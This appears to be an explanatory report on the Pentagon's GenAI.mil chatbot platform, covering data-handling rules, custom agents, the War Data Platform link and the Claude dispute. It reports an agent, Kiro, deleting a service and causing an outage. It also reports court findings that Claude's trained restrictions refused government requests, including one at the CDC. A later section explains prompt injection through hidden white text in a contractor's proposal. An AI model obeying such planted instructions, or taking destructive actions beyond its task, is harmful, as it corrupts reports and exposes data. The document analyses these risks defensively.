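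The Defense Health Agency, which runs the military's hospitals and clinics, uses the chatbot Ask Sage. ExecutiveBiz reported that Ask Sage has an IL5 authorization to process protected health information (PHI). Ask Sage and Gemini had opposite rules on health data at the same Impact Level, so the level alone doesn't determine what personal data a chatbot may handle.

### What privacy law adds

An Impact Level mostly serves to prevent unauthorized access to data. Privacy law also covers how the government itself handles the data, such as why it collects a home address, which offices and companies receive it, and how long they keep it.

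The Privacy Act of 1974 applies most strictly to a "system of records", a collection from which staff regularly retrieve information about people by name, number or another identifier. A personnel database that clerks search by DoD ID number is a typical example. A folder of letters filed by date usually doesn't qualify, even if every letter contains a name. An agency that runs a system of records must publish a notice about it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Department of the Air Force (2026) requires its program managers to submit a draft notice at least 180 days before a new system starts.

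Whether a chatbot counts as a "system of records" under the Privacy Act is debatable. GSA (2026) decided that USAi doesn't, because nobody regularly searches it by personal identifier, and the Defense Health Agency decided the same about Ask Sage. GenAI.mil could become a harder case, because a clerk who keeps one saved chat for each soldier and finds them by name is using the site much like a personnel database. However, one clerk's habits probably wouldn't change the legal status of the whole site.

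The other main requirement is a privacy impact assessment (PIA), in which an agency explains what personal data a system handles and how the agency limits the risks. OUSD(P&R), the Pentagon's personnel office, says the requirement comes from section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002, which covers new or substantially changed systems that handle PII from the public.

The military does its assessments on DD Form 2930. Section 1, which is meant for publication, covers the system's purpose, the people and companies that receive the data, the legal authority for collecting it and the schedule for destroying it. Section 2 covers the types of data, with extra questions about Social Security numbers, and protections such as locks and encryption. Officials also use it to rate the harm a leak could do as low, moderate or high, which is separate from the cloud Impact Levels.

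On 4 May 2024, officials approved the privacy impact assessment for GEARS, the Army's system for routing documents for approval. This allowed GEARS to process personal and health information (Archer, 2024, *GEARS can now include PII and PHI, use caution*). Something similar may have happened with GenAI.mil, where the department could have opened the site first and finished the privacy work later.

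GenAI.mil must have held some personal data from its first day, because users log in with a common access card. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* for a small chatbot that answers staff questions about policy lists six kinds of PII that the agency collects just to identify users, including names, DoD ID numbers and work email addresses. The January ban must therefore have applied only to what users type and upload.

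Pentagon offices disagree on whether data about their own staff requires a privacy impact assessment. DD Form 2930, the form used for these assessments, covers federal employees, but OUSW(A&S), the acquisition office, describes assessments as excluding information on DoD personnel. GenAI.mil would now need an assessment even under that narrower view, because the site reportedly accepts information about children and emergency contacts, and the form treats military family members as part of the general public.

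### The rule from January to November

The ban that the Marine Corps and the Navy announced in January still appeared in public documents that August. In a Defense Logistics Agency briefing dated 5 August, Olness listed PII and PHI as "strictly prohibited". An AI model seems to have drafted part of the briefing, so the line might have come from older guidance. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), published on 31 August, also describes Navy guidance as prohibiting both, but its reporter may have been relying on the January memo. The two sources show that people were still repeating the old rule, but they are weaker evidence of what the site's own terms allowed.

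According to Semper Admin Portal, the guide for Marines, GenAI.mil may now process CUI and 36 categories of PII, but PHI and classified information are still prohibited. The portal cites a "GenAI.mil Platform Data-Handling Authorization" that its subject matter expert provided on 29 November 2026. Officials may have signed the document weeks or months earlier.

The authorization does not appear to be public, and no other public source seems to mention it. GenAI.mil also appears to have no published privacy assessment. The Department of War CIO's index, *DoW Component Privacy Impact Assessments*, has 22 entries for the department's agencies and offices, but none for CDAO or the research and engineering office that oversees it.

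Someone may still have done an assessment. The index may be out of date, and the department may withhold even Section 1 if publication would raise security concerns. The list of 36 categories strongly suggests that someone filled in the form.

### Whether the change applies outside the Marine Corps

The authorization probably covers everyone who uses the site, since its title refers to the platform. It would be strange to approve a shared system for Marines' home addresses but not for soldiers'.

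No public evidence shows that any other service has adopted the new rule. The IL5 approval didn't override the Navy's ban in January, and the new authorization may not either, since the Navy doesn't appear to have withdrawn the ban. A sailor who uploads a call list because a Marine guide allows it could still be breaking a Navy rule.

Marines are in a better, though imperfect, position because the portal states that the authorization replaces MARADMIN 018/26 on data types. Headquarters would normally change such an order with another message, but none seems to be public. Semper Admin Portal's *MARADMIN 018/26*, a separate summary of the January order, still lists PII as barred and does not mention the change. A Marine who relied on the newer page in good faith would have a good defense, but it would still be wise to check the terms on GenAI.mil before uploading anything sensitive.

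### The 36 categories

Semper Admin Portal lists the categories in alphabetical order. They are easier to understand in groups:

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Work and service | Name, rank or grade, position or title, duty address, duty telephone, work email, employment information, education information, military records, "records" |
| Home and family | Home address, home or cell phone, personal email, emergency contact, marital status, child information, mother's middle or maiden name |
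| Identity numbers and documents | DoD ID number, Social Security number, driver's license, passport information, other ID number |
| Physical traits and origins | Biometrics (such as fingerprints), photo, sex, race or ethnicity, birth date, place of birth, citizenship |
| Health and belief | Medical information, disability information, religious preference |
| Money, law and security | Financial information, legal status, law enforcement information, security information |

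The list is almost identical to the checklist on DD Form 2930. *MIRS PIA Sec. 1 and 2* (2021), completed by USMEPCOM, the command that processes recruits, uses the form's 2017 edition, which has 37 named boxes. GenAI.mil's 36 categories match every box except PHI, though GenAI.mil uses "sex" where the form uses "gender". The Air Force also used "sex" when it filled in the newer edition of February 2025, which is consistent with GenAI.mil's wording.

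So whoever wrote the authorization probably ticked every named box except PHI, or copied the list from someone who had. If so, the categories may not mean quite what they are taken to mean on the portal. In Section 2, officials check the PII that a system "will" collect. An official answering honestly about a chatbot with file upload would tick nearly everything, since users can put nearly anything into it. Those ticks would describe what could end up in the system, without recommending that people put it there. But the portal's document is called an authorization, so whoever wrote it may well have intended to give permission.

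The categories are also broad. "Records" could cover most files in a personnel office, and "other ID number" covers any number that the form doesn't name. USMEPCOM used the form's extra "other" space for aptitude test results and recruits' identification numbers, but a GenAI.mil user could probably fit both under an existing category. The portal's instruction to enter PII only if its category is on the list therefore excludes very little apart from PHI.

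The categories differ greatly in risk. The U.S. Air Force's *AF Information Technology Categorization and Selection Checklist v2.0* rates names, ranks and work phone numbers as possibly low risk, and birth dates and DoD ID numbers as possibly moderate. It requires a high rating for five of GenAI.mil's categories: Social Security numbers, passport numbers, medical information, law enforcement information and security information. The portal gives no separate instructions for those five, except on the boundary between medical information and PHI.

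### Medical information and PHI

The hardest part of the new rule is that it permits "medical information" but forbids PHI, though the two sound like the same thing in ordinary English. The department treats them as different. The Military Health System's *MHS GENESIS OC3 Electronic Health Record CORE* (2026) names them separately among the data in the military's electronic health records.

Whether medical information counts as protected health information (PHI) depends mostly on who holds it. HIPAA applies to health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It generally doesn't cover health details in an employer's personnel files. If a Marine tells a platoon sergeant about a sprained ankle and the sergeant writes it on a training plan, that note is probably medical information but not PHI, even though the clinic's record of the same injury is PHI.

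Deciding whether information is protected health information (PHI) sometimes takes legal training. For example, a clinic may lawfully give a commander a note about a Marine's fitness for duty. A lawyer could argue that the commander's copy is no longer PHI, because HIPAA binds clinics but not commanders. Under a footnote on DD Form 2930, officials should consult the general counsel about what counts as PHI. That is reasonable for someone designing a system, but much less so for a corporal who has to finish a task quickly.

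Semper Admin Portal's rule seems stricter than the law, which makes the decision easier. Its examples of forbidden data are medical records, mental health information, claims to TRICARE (the military's health insurance) and "other healthcare data". That list rules out the commander's copy of the clinic note, which is a medical record. It also rules out a sergeant's own remark that a Marine seems depressed, although the remark probably isn't legally PHI. Marines should follow the portal's examples rather than attempt the legal analysis.

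Likewise, if the helicopter squadron is a Marine squadron, the mechanics' home addresses may now stay in its maintenance schedule. The note about a mechanic's bad back may stay if the mechanic told the squadron about it, but not if someone copied the information from a medical file.

There may be a contractual reason why PHI is the only category still barred. Under HIPAA, a company that handles PHI for a hospital normally has to sign a "business associate agreement" with specific duties. The Defense Health Agency's *DHA Ask Sage* (2025), a published privacy assessment, mentions such agreements with the contractors who run its system. It is not public whether Google has signed one for GenAI.mil. If it hasn't, that would explain the remaining ban.

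### An award nomination under both rules

Suppose a Marine sergeant pulled a crewmate out of a burning truck, and a clerk wants Gemini's help with the award nomination. The file has the sergeant's name, rank and DoD ID number, and a witness statement that mentions burned hands. Someone then adds the clinic's note about the burns.

| Item in the file | January rule | November rule |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Take it out | May go in |
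| Rank | Take it out, to be safe | May go in |
| DoD ID number | Take it out | May go in, but Gemini doesn't need it |
| Witness's mention of burned hands | Take it out if the sergeant is identifiable | Probably may go in, as medical information |
| Clinic note | Take it out | Take it out |

In January the clerk could have replaced the name with a placeholder and restored it after Gemini had written the text. This works for one award, but the file may still not have been anonymous, because a rank, a unit, a date and a rescue from a burning truck could easily identify one person. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users praised the site for drafting award packages, and some of them presumably left the names in.

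Under the November rule, the clerk can upload the name and rank as they are. The portal's instructions also limit Marines to entering only the PII that a task needs, so the clerk should still remove the ID number, which isn't needed to write about courage.

If the nomination is one PDF, the clerk has to remove the page with the clinic note before uploading the file, even though the rest is acceptable. The clerk may still describe the burns from the witness's account. Most mistakes will probably come from overlooking a page like this, because personnel packages often arrive as one scanned document and few people read every page before attaching it.

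### What to do after a mistake

If the clerk uploads the clinic note anyway, it may or may not count as a privacy breach. The Department of the Air Force requires its people to report potential breaches as well as actual ones, so an airman in this position shouldn't try to settle the question alone. Its June 2026 memo sets out these steps:

1. Whoever discovers the problem tells the unit's privacy manager without delay.
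2. The privacy manager files a preliminary report in the Defense Privacy Information Management System. Nobody else may enter it.
3. Within 24 hours of learning of the breach, the manager informs a senior official, at least a colonel or civilian equivalent, and the major command above the unit.
4. The command's privacy manager has another 24 hours to notify the Air Force privacy office.
5. Within 48 hours of the notification, the Air Force privacy officer reviews the report and sends it to the Pentagon's privacy directorate.
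6. After resolving the problem, the privacy manager files a final report on how many people it affected, what the risk was and how to prevent a repeat.

The reports must not name anyone involved, so that they don't leak more personal data. Commanders must ensure that the person responsible takes remedial training. Breaches that affect 250 or more people, a number that one battalion roster could exceed, also go into a monthly report for committees of Congress.

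Unlike MARADMIN 018/26, the Air Force memo explicitly warns that service members who fail to report a breach violate Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. An airman could therefore be in more legal trouble for failing to report a mistaken upload than for the upload itself.

Officials may also have to notify the people whose data is in the file. The department's breach form, published by Washington Headquarters Services, includes questions about whether officials did so within 10 working days and whether they offered credit monitoring.

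### The case for opening the site

Personnel offices work largely with information about named people. The U.S. Air Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2025) for its pay and personnel system, for example, lists 24 of the 36 categories, including religious preference and Social Security numbers. Under the January rule, a personnel office could use Gemini to explain a regulation but not to apply it to a particular airman.

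Placeholders are a poor substitute for real names when many people are involved. A clerk who removes the names from 60 performance evaluations has to put all 60 back, and one mistake gives someone the wrong evaluation. People are also more likely to ignore a rule that makes ordinary work this awkward.

GSA accepted in its assessment of USAi that names and email addresses can be expected to appear in prompts when staff use it for approved tasks such as drafting letters and summarizing documents.

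### The case against

The strongest objection is the amount of personal data that GenAI.mil could accumulate. If 1% of its roughly 1.7 million users each uploaded one roster of 100 people, the site would hold 17,000 files containing 1.7 million personal entries, and no personnel office would know where they all were.

Those files would be copies of data that already exists in systems with known owners, published notices and destruction schedules. How long GenAI.mil keeps its copies isn't public. A soldier whose address appears in someone else's upload probably won't know about it and so can't object. The Ask Sage assessment states that people can object only through the system that originally collected their data.

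Social Security numbers are the hardest category to justify allowing on GenAI.mil. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 1000.30* (2012) requires all personnel to reduce or eliminate their use wherever possible. It forbids them in spreadsheets and electronic reports unless the use meets specific criteria, and it also covers partly masked numbers. Nothing in the November list suggests that the department has withdrawn this policy. A spreadsheet of Social Security numbers may therefore be allowed on GenAI.mil but still forbidden under *DoDI 1000.30*.

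A practical reason to include them is that many older personnel documents have the number printed on every page, and redacting it by hand takes time. That justifies tolerating the numbers in old documents, but not encouraging people to enter them. Passport numbers and fingerprints raise the same problem, since it's hard to think of much writing that Gemini would do better with either.

Allowing names, ranks and contact details was a sensible change. A shorter list of permitted data would have brought most of the benefit and exposed much less in a breach. The department may have had good reasons for allowing almost every type of data on the form, but it hasn't published them.

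### How two civilian agencies handle it

The Department of Health and Human Services took the opposite approach. It offers ChatGPT to all its divisions but prohibits staff from entering PII, PHI or CUI (HHS, 2025). The ban also covers nonpublic information about the workforce, so a manager could hardly use ChatGPT for an award nomination. The rule is easy to remember but greatly limits what the tool can do.

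GSA relies more on reviewing what people use the chatbot for than on lists of data. A committee approves general uses and looks more closely at any that involve a significant amount of PII. Staff accept rules of behavior before they get access, and they see a reminder on the site not to enter unnecessary sensitive details. For example, a manager could name an employee in a letter, but a project to analyze thousands of personnel files would need its own review.

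GSA's approach seems to suit a chatbot better than a checklist of categories does, because the risk depends so much on the task. DD Form 2930 puts one name in an award nomination in the same category as 10,000 names in a spreadsheet. GSA's approach would be harder to run for three million people, since a committee can't examine every new use, but the Pentagon could reserve committee review for bulk uploads and the five categories the Air Force rates as high risk.

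## Custom agents and live military databases

When GenAI.mil opened, Gemini worked with what users typed or uploaded and what it found on the web. From March 2026, users could also build their own assistants. By August, at least one Pentagon office was describing a connection to live military databases, which raises harder security questions than uploading a file does.

### Agent Designer

Agent Designer opened on GenAI.mil on 10 March 2026 as part of Gemini. A user describes a task in ordinary English, and the tool builds an assistant, or agent, that can repeat it. For example, a supply sergeant who writes a report on overdue parts every Monday can give an agent the instructions, the report's format and the relevant regulation once, then add only the new list of parts each week.

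Google and the Pentagon described the tool differently. Kelly, announcing it for Google, limited it to unclassified work and gave modest examples, such as drafting award submissions or breaking a project into a checklist. In *Launch of Agent Designer*, the Department of War promised agents that take in data from various sources, turn CUI images into memos and analyze financial data. Some ready-made agents were available from the start, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon says employees can create their own ‘custom AI assistants’* (2026).

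In the technology industry, "agent" usually means software that acts on a person's instructions, for example by answering emails. The agents on GenAI.mil could do much less in the spring of 2026. Silas Schaeffer wrote in DefenseScoop that the tool was largely a customizable chatbot builder. His agent wrote a news brief every morning but couldn't email it, even to him. Agents could use only public sources and uploaded files, so they couldn't search an inbox or SharePoint, where many offices keep their documents. The department had advertised agents that teams could share "for immediate deployment", but Schaeffer had to add colleagues one at a time.

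These limits annoyed users but kept mistakes small, because a person had to carry out whatever the agent proposed. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) describes an Amazon agent with fewer limits, Kiro, which reportedly decided to upgrade a service by deleting it and starting over, causing a 13-hour outage. The kind of GenAI.mil agent Schaeffer used couldn't have done that, but the risk will grow if the department gives agents the abilities he wanted.

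Gemini is no longer the only model on the site with this feature. ChatGPT has offered "custom GPTs" there since 31 August 2026, and Vincent says one use is filling out travel forms.

### How many agents people have built

Staff built more than 40,000 agents in the first week, according to *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, an undated Defense One page that Google sponsored, apparently in the fall of 2026. The department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, had expected only a handful. A Pentagon official counted 103,000 agents by mid-April, and CDAO reported "hundreds of thousands" in late June. The Defense One page gives a total of more than half a million since the launch.

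These totals don't show how many agents people still use. The official told Breaking Defense that the agents had run 1.1 million sessions by mid-April, counting each time one person used one agent. That is about 220,000 a week since the launch, but the official gave the current rate as 180,000, so use had probably dropped a little after the first rush. At 180,000 sessions a week, the average agent ran less than twice a week. A few popular agents must account for many of those sessions, so a large share of the others were probably experiments that people abandoned.

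### The War Data Platform

The War Data Platform (WDP) collects data from systems across the military, including logistics, finance, personnel and readiness (how prepared units are to fight). Until January 2026 it was part of Advana, which the Pentagon's financial office created because its business systems mostly couldn't exchange data. The Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), a memo of 9 January, split Advana into three programs and assigned the WDP team to provide "standardized data access" for AI agents and other software, so the department planned from the start to connect AI to this data.

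The platform draws on more than 700 data sources, according to DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026). Much of the work to integrate them is unfinished, and in June the government gave Accenture Federal Services a contract for it worth up to $821 million over five years. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, asked why the military still had no integrated data after earlier contracts that he said totaled billions.

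The most detailed public account of how GenAI.mil uses this data is the August 2026 briefing by Mike Olness, a program manager in the Defense Logistics Agency's standardization office. The briefing is one office's guidance to technical staff, not department policy, and an AI model apparently drafted part of it. Olness uses the example of a military standard, a document that sets technical requirements for equipment. He says Gemini can list the materials the standard requires from an uploaded PDF, and with the WDP can also report what the military has bought under the standard and the average cost.

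Neither CDAO nor Google seems to have published how the connection works, but systems of this kind usually follow these steps:

1. The model turns the user's question into a database query.
2. The database checks what the user may see and runs the query.
3. The matching records go back to the model.
4. The model writes an answer from them.

The first step can introduce errors that are hard to spot. If the sergeant asks how many pumps arrived in June and the model counts the pumps ordered in June, the answer will be wrong even though the number comes from the database.

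### What works now and what is only planned

| Feature | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Building agents with Gemini | 10 March 2026 | In use |
| Searching the department's policy library | 26 June 2026 | Started as a beta, with the full version due later that summer |
| Building custom GPTs with ChatGPT | 31 August 2026 | Announced as a core feature |
| Asking questions of live WDP data | In the briefing of 5 August 2026 | Working, according to Olness |
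| Agents that query the WDP | In the same briefing | Possible, according to Olness, but his example is "visionary" |
| AI that monitors failure data and prompts changes to standards | No date | Only a proposal |
| The same connection on the Secret network | No date | Only a proposal |

The policy library is the best documented link between the two systems. CDAO described it as a search tool moved from the WDP to GenAI.mil, and Gemini was the first model to get it. But the library contains policy documents, not live records of parts and money.

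The evidence for the live connection is much weaker. Olness writes that it "is happening now on the unclassified network", but CDAO doesn't appear to have announced it. It also can't have been widely available in the spring, when Schaeffer found that agents were limited to public sources and uploaded files. Olness's most impressive example, which he also labels "visionary", is a request to find all microcircuits bought in the past two years that failed a thermal shock test, their suppliers, and alternative components with higher success rates. Probably some users had an early version of the link by August, and the briefing makes it sound more finished than it was.

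### Whose data the model can see

According to Olness, Gemini inherits the user's permissions on the WDP. If a maintenance officer who can see maintenance records but not financial ones asks what the Army paid for an engine, Gemini can't query the financial records. To use the connection, people need a WDP account as well as a GenAI.mil login, and they must request access on the WDP to each kind of data they need.

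The inheritance rule is a good one because if Gemini had its own account with access to everything, a user could try to use prompts to get it to reveal records the user had no right to see. Under the rule, clever wording shouldn't help, as long as the database checks permissions rather than the model. Olness doesn't explain which of them does.

The rule depends on the permissions being correct. Someone who changed jobs two years ago may still have access to the old office's data. Without Gemini, that person would have to remember having access and know where to look, but an ordinary question to Gemini might bring up the old records by accident.

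The rule also can't control where an answer goes. GenAI.mil lets users share a snapshot of a chat, and the colleague who receives it may have no WDP permissions. Similarly, if the officer uploads a file to a custom agent and shares the agent, other people may be able to get the file's contents by asking for them. There is no public explanation of how the site handles this.

Inherited permissions also don't help if an intruder takes over someone's account, because the intruder inherits them too. Joshua Copeland, a cybersecurity expert at Tulane University, raised this risk when GenAI.mil launched, months before the briefing on the WDP. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches new Gemini based AI platform* reported his warning that any compromised workstation or card account "now comes with a powerful AI console" that could summarize stolen data.

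### When unclassified facts add up to a secret

A user can also create classified information by combining records they are allowed to see. This problem, known as classification by aggregation or the mosaic effect, could arise from a summary of every squadron's maintenance schedule.

In this invented example, none of the information is classified. Three squadrons have 12 helicopters each. A maintenance database shows that a certain fuel pump fails after about two months of normal flying, and that a helicopter can't fly without it. A logistics database lists the pumps that each base received in the past two months. The squadrons' locations are on their public websites.

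| Squadron | Location | Pumps needed | Pumps delivered | Helicopters that can probably fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Inland US base | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| B | Coastal US base | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| C | Island near a rival country | 12 | 2 | 2 |

The last column comes from combining the databases and isn't in any one of them. It suggests that the squadron nearest the rival can barely fly, unless it has spare pumps in storage. That would be valuable to an enemy planning an attack, so the military could well treat the finished table as Secret.

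An analyst could always have made this table by hand, but would have had to find the right databases, export the records, and match part numbers and unit names that each system may write differently. That could take days, and the analyst would have had time to notice what the result showed. With a model connected to the WDP, a logistics clerk who isn't trying to measure anyone's readiness for war might get the same table in a minute by asking which bases are short of pumps.

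There are almost 57 million ways to choose three data sources from 700. Nearly all of those combinations are harmless and no user has access to every source, but security staff can't review them all in advance. An agent makes this worse because it could produce a new version of the table every morning for everyone who uses it.

Olness makes the user responsible for noticing the problem and says they must take "extreme caution" when combining WDP datasets in a single prompt. He doesn't mention an automatic warning. This is a lot to ask of the clerk, who knows about pumps but may not know which facts about squadron C are secret. In general, only certain officials can decide that information is classified, so the clerk's part is to stop, avoid sharing the answer and ask a security manager.

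By then a table that may be Secret is already in a saved chat on an unclassified system, so the security manager may have to treat it as a spill. Cleaning up that chat removes one copy, but the databases are unchanged, so the next clerk can ask the same question. The people who run the WDP could prevent this more reliably by blocking certain combinations of data, such as unit locations together with shortages of critical parts. That would also hinder some legitimate logistics work, because planners need to know where the shortages are.

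### Instructions hidden in documents

Another risk is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that an AI model will read. The model receives the user's request and the document as one stream of text, and it can mistake a sentence in the document for an instruction to follow.

One of Olness's proposed agents would read a contractor's proposal, check whether the contractor had done the required tests, and look up the company's past failures in the WDP. A dishonest contractor could add a line in white letters on a white page, telling any AI model to report that the product passed every test. The model would read the line even though a human reader wouldn't see it. Web pages can also carry hidden instructions, so web grounding has the same risk.

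The damage from the attack depends on what the model can reach. If Gemini has only the proposal, the worst result is a bad summary. If it can also reach the WDP, hidden instructions could lead it to collect unrelated records. Inherited permissions would limit it to data the user may see, but a senior logistics officer may see a lot. An outside attacker would benefit only if the records then left the network. The agents Schaeffer tested couldn't send anything, but an agent with email could.

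When GenAI.mil opened, TechRadar, citing the news site Cybernews, reported that current models were still susceptible to prompt injection and that countries such as Russia or China could use such attacks for espionage. Neither outlet described a successful attack on GenAI.mil.

The most relevant safeguard is Model Armor, the filter that looks for malicious instructions, but Google's manuals conflict on whether government customers should turn it on. Google also promotes more general protections, and Palmer describes Gemini for Government as built on "Zero Trust", meaning that systems check each request, even from someone already inside the network. This helps against intruders but does less against prompt injection, where a legitimate user's document contains malicious instructions.

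Pentagon officials have discussed agent safety in broad terms. Robert Malpass, the deputy chief AI officer for intelligence, praised a team that evaluates "the safety, the trust, the reliability" of work processes that include AI. Another official told Breaking Defense that the agents' IL5 authorization showed they met rigorous security controls. The authorization is good evidence of how well Google's cloud protects data, but it doesn't show how often an agent obeys a hidden instruction. Measuring that requires testing the agents, and the department hasn't published any such tests.

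### Checking the document and the data

When an answer combines a document with WDP records, Olness tells users to check it against both. For the document, they should open the sources that the model cites and search the original text by hand, in case the model left out context. For the data, they should compare the answer with the WDP's own dashboards or the raw records. A colleague should also review the analysis before anyone uses it to change a standard or judge a contractor.

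He considers false correlations more dangerous than invented text. For example, a model might attribute a part's failures to a requirement in a standard when the real cause was a problem in the supply chain. Both the failures and the requirement would be real, so checking each separately wouldn't reveal the mistake. Someone who knows the part has to judge whether the explanation makes sense.

Checking the model's answer against a dashboard may also miss errors, because both may use the same faulty records. The Pentagon has never passed a full financial audit. *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its comptroller, Jules Hurst, said in November 2026 that the department couldn't fix all its old systems in two years, so it was moving their data into the WDP, where staff use AI to match transactions and find erroneous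 sources. In September auditors gave the platform a clean opinion on its financial controls, according to a department release listed by Newsroom America. But those controls don't correct a delivery that a warehouse entered wrongly. If the number of pumps on squadron C's island looks strange, the clerk may still need to call the warehouse.

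## What the military may use Gemini for

An intelligence analyst might want Gemini to summarize foreign news reports about a rival's naval port. The network doesn't prevent this, because the reports are public. The department's staff instructions might forbid it if they limited the site to office work. Google's contract with the department could also forbid it, as AI companies often ban certain uses of their models.

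Of the three limits on GenAI.mil, the limit on data is by far the clearest. The network restricts data, so an officer can't upload a Secret plan for a raid but can ask which bridges lead to a particular town. The department can discipline staff who use the site for the wrong purpose. A breach of contract is a matter between the department and Google.

### What officials said it was for

Google Cloud said at launch that the product supports "unclassified business processes", such as onboarding new staff and speeding up contracts. It also gave the example of risk assessments for operational planning, which fits this description less well, although planners assess the risks of parades and training exercises too.

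Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described more ambitious uses when he announced that the department was launching the site "for three primary use cases", which DefenseScoop identified as organizational, intelligence and warfighting activities. Taken literally, warfighting includes combat. But Michael also said the department would later bring the models to higher classification levels, so he may have been describing the whole program rather than what Gemini would do on the unclassified network.

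Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026) supports the narrower reading. It sets up seven priority projects and puts GenAI.mil under "Enterprise", the heading for general office work. Other projects cover warfighting and intelligence. One of them, Agent Network, is for AI that helps with tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. However, Hegseth also wanted GenAI.mil to offer models "at all classification levels", and an office tool for Secret work could easily end up being used to plan real operations.

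The plainest statement came in August 2026, when ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil. Pentagon and OpenAI officials did not intend to use the site's models, which include Gemini, for combat, according to Military Times, which cited Defense One. No public order seems to turn that intention into a prohibition. The officials apparently didn't define combat either. Firing a missile clearly counts, but it is less clear whether calculating the fuel for planned air strikes does.

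### An exercise order, reports to Congress and Army doctrine

The best-known military use of GenAI.mil is a complete operations order that the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that commands several divisions, wrote for an exercise. An operations order tells each unit what to do, when and with what support. The exercise was set in the area of US Southern Command, which covers Central and South America and the Caribbean. Nine writers finished the order in six weeks, and the department told Congress in May 2026 that such an order traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Gemini was the only model on the site at the time.

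If those figures are right, the corps worked four to six times faster than usual with fewer people. The figures come from a department that wanted to show Congress its program was working. Military Times doesn't report how large the usual staff is, how much of the text Gemini wrote, or whether the order was any good. Nine experienced planners with no other duties might have beaten the usual time without AI.

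The order was for an exercise, not combat, so it was within the officials' stated intention. But writing it takes much the same steps as writing an order for a war, and exercises prepare people for war. Planners who get used to working this way will presumably want to do the same for a real operation. The main obstacle on GenAI.mil would be that real orders tend to be Secret. The ban on classified data therefore probably does more to keep Gemini out of combat planning than any statement about its purpose.

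Reports to Congress are clearly office work. In June 2026, Pentagon officials boasted of generating them with AI, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). The headline quotes the advice "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can".

That advice is worrying, because Congress uses these reports to oversee the department and decide what to fund. If Gemini invents a figure for ammunition stocks and the drafter doesn't verify it as required, lawmakers might cut funding for ammunition the military needs. Administrative work can therefore have high stakes, and none of the limits on purpose would prevent this kind of error.

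Editing Army doctrine, the official guidance on how the Army fights, is routine document work, but soldiers' lives may later depend on the result, as with a manual on Arctic warfare. Task & Purpose reports that the people who write doctrine started with CamoGPT and now use the commercial models on GenAI.mil. They use AI to generate ideas, correct grammar, and analyze reports and data from current exercises.

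### The demand for "any lawful use"

AI companies usually have a usage policy that lists what customers agree not to do with a model, even if it is legal. Hegseth rejected such lists in his January strategy memo. It was one of three coordinated memos on AI, data and innovation issued the same day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

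Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the undersecretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told CDAO to bring the department's AI guidance into line with the memo.

The clause limits what a supplier can forbid. It doesn't give individual users any new permission, so a sergeant still has to follow orders about how to use GenAI.mil. The remaining limits come from the law and the department's own policies, and the department can change its policies without asking Google. Its lawyers would usually be the first to judge whether a use is lawful.

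A good argument for Hegseth's demand is that elected leaders and the officers under them answer for military decisions, and a commander shouldn't have to wonder during an operation whether a software company approves. The main argument against it is that something can be legal only because nobody has written a law about it yet, which is likely with a technology that changes this fast.

### Why Claude is not on the site

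Anthropic made that argument, and the dispute that followed kept its Claude models off GenAI.mil. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the negotiations in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic and the department began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil in the fall of 2025, and the department told the company to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could choose and attack a target without a person deciding that it should.

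Anthropic argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" at a meeting in February 2026, but said the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He set a deadline of 27 February. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems.

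Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August the California court ruled that the measures were "illegal and baseless" and that the government had punished the company for its criticism. But it also said the department was free to choose its AI supplier, so leaving Claude off GenAI.mil was not illegal in itself.

But in the latest ruling, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work. *Federal court says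 US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the ruling allows the Pentagon to continue removing Claude and barring it from defense work.

The courts also differed on how much control Anthropic had. The California court found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running on a national security system, and no technical means of enforcing its usage policy for the military. The D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. These findings are compatible, because a company can train a model to refuse requests before delivering it. The California court noted that one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

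Google also trains Gemini to decline some requests, so a contract that allows every lawful use doesn't guarantee that the model will carry out every lawful request.

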